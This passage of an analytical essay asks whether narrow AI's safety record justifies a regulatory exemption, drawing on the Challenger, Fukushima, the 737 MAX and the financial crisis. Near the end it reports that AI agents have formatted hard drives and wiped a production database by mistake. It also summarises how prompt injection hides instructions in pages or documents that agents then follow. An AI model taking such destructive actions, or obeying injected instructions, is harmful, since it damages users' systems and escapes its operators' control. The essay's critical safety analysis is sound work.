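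Narrow AI has no common limit that could have been stretched, but a company could still loosen its own limits, for example by letting a trading program take larger positions after each month without incident. Outsiders rarely see such limits, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that this does not happen.

### Short records and changed systems

The record of narrow AI does not support the conclusion that people draw from it. Ten years without a catastrophe cannot rule out an annual risk of 25 percent, and few of the systems in that record were superhuman, autonomous and in charge of something dangerous all at once.

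TEPCO's record also looked safer than it should have because the company considered only its own stretch of coast. Acton and Hibbs cite a list of twelve tsunamis higher than 10 meters in and around Japan since 1498, six of them higher than 20 meters, but none on that stretch. The record of narrow AI likewise looks worse if it includes other automated machines, because it then covers the Therac-25 and Boeing 737 MAX accidents. TEPCO had a physical reason to treat its straight shoreline differently, and a defender of narrow AI needs a comparable reason to leave these machines out. Unlike learning systems, they followed written rules, but this difference does not obviously favor learning systems, whose workings are harder to inspect.

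In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre writes that the permitted tools are probably manageable "at least as long as they stay comparable in power and capability" to today's best systems. He does not assume that the future will resemble the past, so premise 3 becomes a condition that somebody has to enforce. A rule that exempted systems just because they are narrow would not enforce it, because a system can become much more powerful without becoming broader.

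The shuttle's booster joint shows how little a good record may say about a modified system. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the Titan III, on which Thiokol based the joint, was one of the most reliable solid rockets ever made. Thiokol hoped that borrowing from it would save money and avoid new design problems. But besides replacing the Titan's tight insulation with putty, it made several other changes:

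- Adding a backup ring meant lengthening one part of the joint, so the joint bent more easily under pressure.
- The Titan's manufacturer molded each ring in one piece, while the shuttle's rings consisted of sections glued together.
- NASA planned to reuse each booster case up to 20 times.

Some of these changes were meant to make the joint safer, and each may have seemed small compared with the Titan's record. TEPCO made a milder mistake at Fukushima when it applied a wave height from a port 50 kilometers away to its own site, where the same tsunami could have behaved differently.

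The argument about narrow AI also depends on applying a safety record from one use to another. AlphaFold's record comes from scientists who read its predictions and decide what to do next, so it is weak evidence about the safety of a program that designs a molecule and sends the recipe to an automated laboratory. Aguirre suggests combining several AI components and ordinary software into larger systems that people can monitor. None of the parts would be close to human-level general AI, although the whole might be very general and very capable. Human oversight could make such a system easier to control than a single opaque program. But each part's safety record would come from using it on its own, much as the reputation of the Therac-25's software came from earlier machines with hardware interlocks.

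### Outside evidence and the burden of proof

In February 1979 the NASA engineer Leon Ray visited two O-ring manufacturers and described the shuttle's joint to them. Officials at one, Precision Rubber Products, said the gap was larger than any in their experience and thought NASA should consider a different kind of seal. The Commission found no record that anyone told Thiokol about this. In 1985 an outside safety panel advised NASA to stop treating the shuttle as an ordinary operational vehicle. Another independent team repeated the advice in 1999, four years before the loss of Columbia.

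Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar chance. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the United States ordered its nuclear plants to take extra precautions. The National Diet's commission concluded that the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if the regulator had passed these measures on to TEPCO and the company had adopted them. In finance, much longer histories of market prices existed, but the banks' analysts did at least study what a fall in house prices would do.

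Supporters of narrow AI vary in how they treat outside evidence. Aguirre acknowledges that narrow systems may have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. He would restrict the public release of powerful models because users can strip out their safety measures. Sanders and Casar's bill would prohibit systems that can help design chemical weapons. Suleyman, by contrast, offered molecule development as an example of AI with virtually no existential risk, although researchers had already used such AI to design nerve agents. He may be right, since a nerve agent would not end humanity, but low existential risk does not rule out lesser disasters.

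Shuttle engineers who urged caution had to prove that flying was dangerous. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board adds that managers did not hold themselves to the same standard. During Columbia's last flight, their management team met irregularly and let unchallenged opinions prevail. In Japan, the Diet's commission had to use its legal power to get evidence that the regulator had asked plant operators to justify not planning for a long loss of power. The commission also found that TEPCO resisted new safety rules partly because they might weaken its position in lawsuits. The inquiries into the financial crisis describe this burden of proof less directly, although the US commission complained that risk managers had ended up justifying risks.

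Exempting narrow AI would also require critics to show that a particular system was dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar position on AI in general in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argue that this does not require drastic policy interventions. On that view, anyone who wants such interventions has to make the case for them.

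This resembles the shuttle cases only in part. NASA's rule was that a launch needed proof of safety, and managers reversed it under pressure. Most software makers never had to prove that their products were safe, so there was no such rule to reverse. A legislature that exempted narrow AI would also be doing so in public, where opponents could object. The burden of proof can reasonably vary with the possible harm. Demanding a safety case for a junk mail filter would be wasteful, because its worst mistake is usually a lost message. Makers of medical devices and aircraft already have to satisfy regulators. But it would be a mistake to let a system that can do great harm escape both safety case requirements and existing regulation because narrow AI has a good reputation.

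### Growing exposure

The banks that trusted calm years borrowed more and helped push up the house prices that later fell. NASA's confidence also increased its risk, but in smaller ways. Feynman found that before the Challenger accident, NASA planned to run the main engines at 109 percent of their rated power on future flights, instead of 104 percent, to lift heavier payloads. The engineers estimated that turbine blades would crack in about half the time at the higher setting. Before the Columbia accident, NASA cut its safety staff because it assumed contractors would take over the work.

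In February 2011, one month before the tsunami, Japan's regulator allowed Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi to operate for another ten years. Its review focused on aging equipment and did not reassess the tsunami hazard. If the site could expect a severe flood about once every thousand years, the extension added about a 1 percent chance that one would strike while the unit was running.

A safe harbor for narrow AI would deliberately increase exposure to it. Aguirre expects companies that cannot build ever larger general systems to make smaller ones better, more diverse and more specialized. More people would then rely on them for more things, which would be good if they were safe. Unlike the banks' lending, which made mortgages riskier, using a system more would usually not make each use more dangerous. Trading programs are an exception because they react to one another's orders, and recommendation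 systems may be another because people change what they post to suit the ranking. Growing exposure to narrow AI as a whole is still a prediction.

### One machine and many

Vaughan's cycle needs an organization that repeatedly reviews the same system against its own standard. NASA and Thiokol met before every launch, and their original standard allowed no damage to the O-rings. Nobody meets to approve narrow AI as a whole, and no engineer ever specified what it should do. People can still cite narrow AI's safe record as evidence that it is safe, but they cannot normalize its deviance in Vaughan's sense. A hospital could normalize deviance in its own diagnostic program, as could an army in its own air defenses.

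The variety of narrow systems also makes their safe record stronger evidence, in one respect, than the record of a single design. Suppose a shuttle design has a 20 percent chance of containing a fault that appears only in the cold. After 24 flights in mild weather, the chance is still 20 percent, because every flight used the same design and none tested it in the cold. Now suppose that 24 unrelated systems each have a 20 percent chance of containing a serious fault, and that any such fault would appear within a year. The chance that all 24 get through the year without one appearing is only about 0.5 percent. If they do, there is good reason to think that such faults are rarer than people feared.

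This works only if the systems are independent and have met the conditions that would expose their faults. Mortgages from different parts of the country looked independent until house prices fell nearly everywhere. Narrow systems may share suppliers, training data or software libraries, so one unusual event could affect many of them at once.

A clean record for a varied class of systems can also hide a few dangerous ones. Suppose 1,000 narrow systems have each run for ten years and only ten of them control anything dangerous. If each of those ten has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance that none has done so is about 37 percent. In that case, the class would have 10,000 system-years without a catastrophe, and the rule of three would put the annual risk below 0.03 percent per system. The risk from each of the ten would be more than 30 times that limit.

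By Acton and Hibbs's count in 2012, civilian reactors had released large amounts of radiation about once in every 7,500 reactor-years of operation. That average combines reactors of many designs, on both high and low ground, so it was a poor guide to the risk at Fukushima Daiichi, which was built 10 meters above sea level on a coast that a 15-meter wave could reach.

Some narrow systems have built-in limits, which neither the shuttle nor the banks had. A Go program that can only output a move will not become dangerous because its next version plays better. Premise 3 is true for such a program, and anyone can confirm this by checking what the program is connected to, so the ten-year record adds almost no evidence. The record matters much more for systems that can trade, steer or fire, but few such records exist so far.

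### Vaughan's idea applied to advanced AI

Researchers have begun to apply Vaughan's work to AI, but mainly to general systems. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, examined the laboratories that build the most advanced models. From the Challenger accident, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the two 737 MAX crashes, they drew four mechanisms:

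- *Production pressure* makes safety work look like an obstacle and shifts the burden of proof to those who urge caution.
- *False assurance from prior success* leads people to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.
- *Structural secrecy*, Vaughan's term, means that the division of labor and the chain of command keep warnings from people who could act on them.
- *Erosion of independent oversight* happens when regulators grow too close to the companies they regulate, or let companies check themselves.

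Barkett and colleagues argue that all four features are present in AI laboratories. The laboratories compete with one another, and so do their governments. Staff treat good test results and uneventful releases as evidence of safety. Several safety researchers have resigned and said publicly that their employers put products first. The companies also write, apply and enforce their own safety policies.

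This evidence mostly concerns the conditions for normalization. Finding the process itself would require records like NASA's review documents, which show engineers accepting a particular anomaly and then citing that acceptance. Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof." Resignations and policy changes might also come from organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues add that AI laboratories are much more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing was, though they doubt that awareness is enough.

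Two of their supporting claims are too strong. They call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety, but a clean record is evidence of safety, though often weak. They also cite the review by Sedlar and colleagues as a sign that these mechanisms occur in any organization managing risk under competitive pressure, but Sedlar and colleagues did not choose papers in a way that could show this.

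Their most useful proposal is to collect successive versions of the laboratories' safety policies, code each revision as looser or stricter, and compare the revision dates with the dates of new safety information and of competitors' moves. If laboratories are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, but if they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitors' moves and the wording should become steadily more permissive. This work could start now because the policies are public.

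The timing would be hard to interpret, because a rival's release and a new safety finding may come in the same month. Loosening a rule can also be the right response to evidence, as it was when the FAA dropped its special maintenance program for airliners with three or four engines. Researchers would therefore have to judge the reasons given for each change as well as whether it loosened or tightened the rule.

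The paper's history of the 737 MAX is the part closest to narrow AI. Boeing modified its existing 737 instead of designing a new airplane, partly so that regulators would certify the result as a variant and airlines could avoid expensive simulator training. Larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added a program called MCAS to compensate. MCAS began as a minor system that would act only in rare cases when the nose pitched steeply upward. During development Boeing gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and staff judged each change acceptable.

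MCAS had one narrow task, and its history combines a moving limit with a good record carried over to a changed machine. MCAS followed written rules and was not a learning system, but Boeing's way of approving the changes did not depend on that difference. A company could approve changes to a learning system in the same way.

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to the use of language models in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on the blog Embrace The Red. He writes about agents, programs that let a language model act through other software, for example by sending messages or changing files. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads, and the agent may follow them. Rehberger argues that because most runs go well, companies relax their guard or stop having people check what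 agents do, and "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

Rehberger points out that agents have already formatted hard drives and wiped a production database by mistake. Vendors sell agents while warning customers that the agents might compromise their computers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) linked to Rehberger's essay in a post also called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* and wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious, widely reported economic harm.

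The essay gives examples of companies dropping their precautions but doesn't count how often this happens. It also uses Vaughan's term in the looser sense of skipping safeguards. Its strongest point is that attackers can wait until a system is widely used and worth attacking. The rule of three assumes a fixed chance of failure, so it doesn't account for this, and a period without failures may mean only that nobody has tried to attack the system.

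That reasoning also applies to narrow systems with opponents, such as fraud detectors. KataGo's weakness, too, was found only when researchers looked for one. Prompt injection itself is mostly a problem for general models, because they can follow instructions written in ordinary language. If a simple junk mail filter reads a hidden command to delete a customer's files, it can still only decide whether the message is junk.
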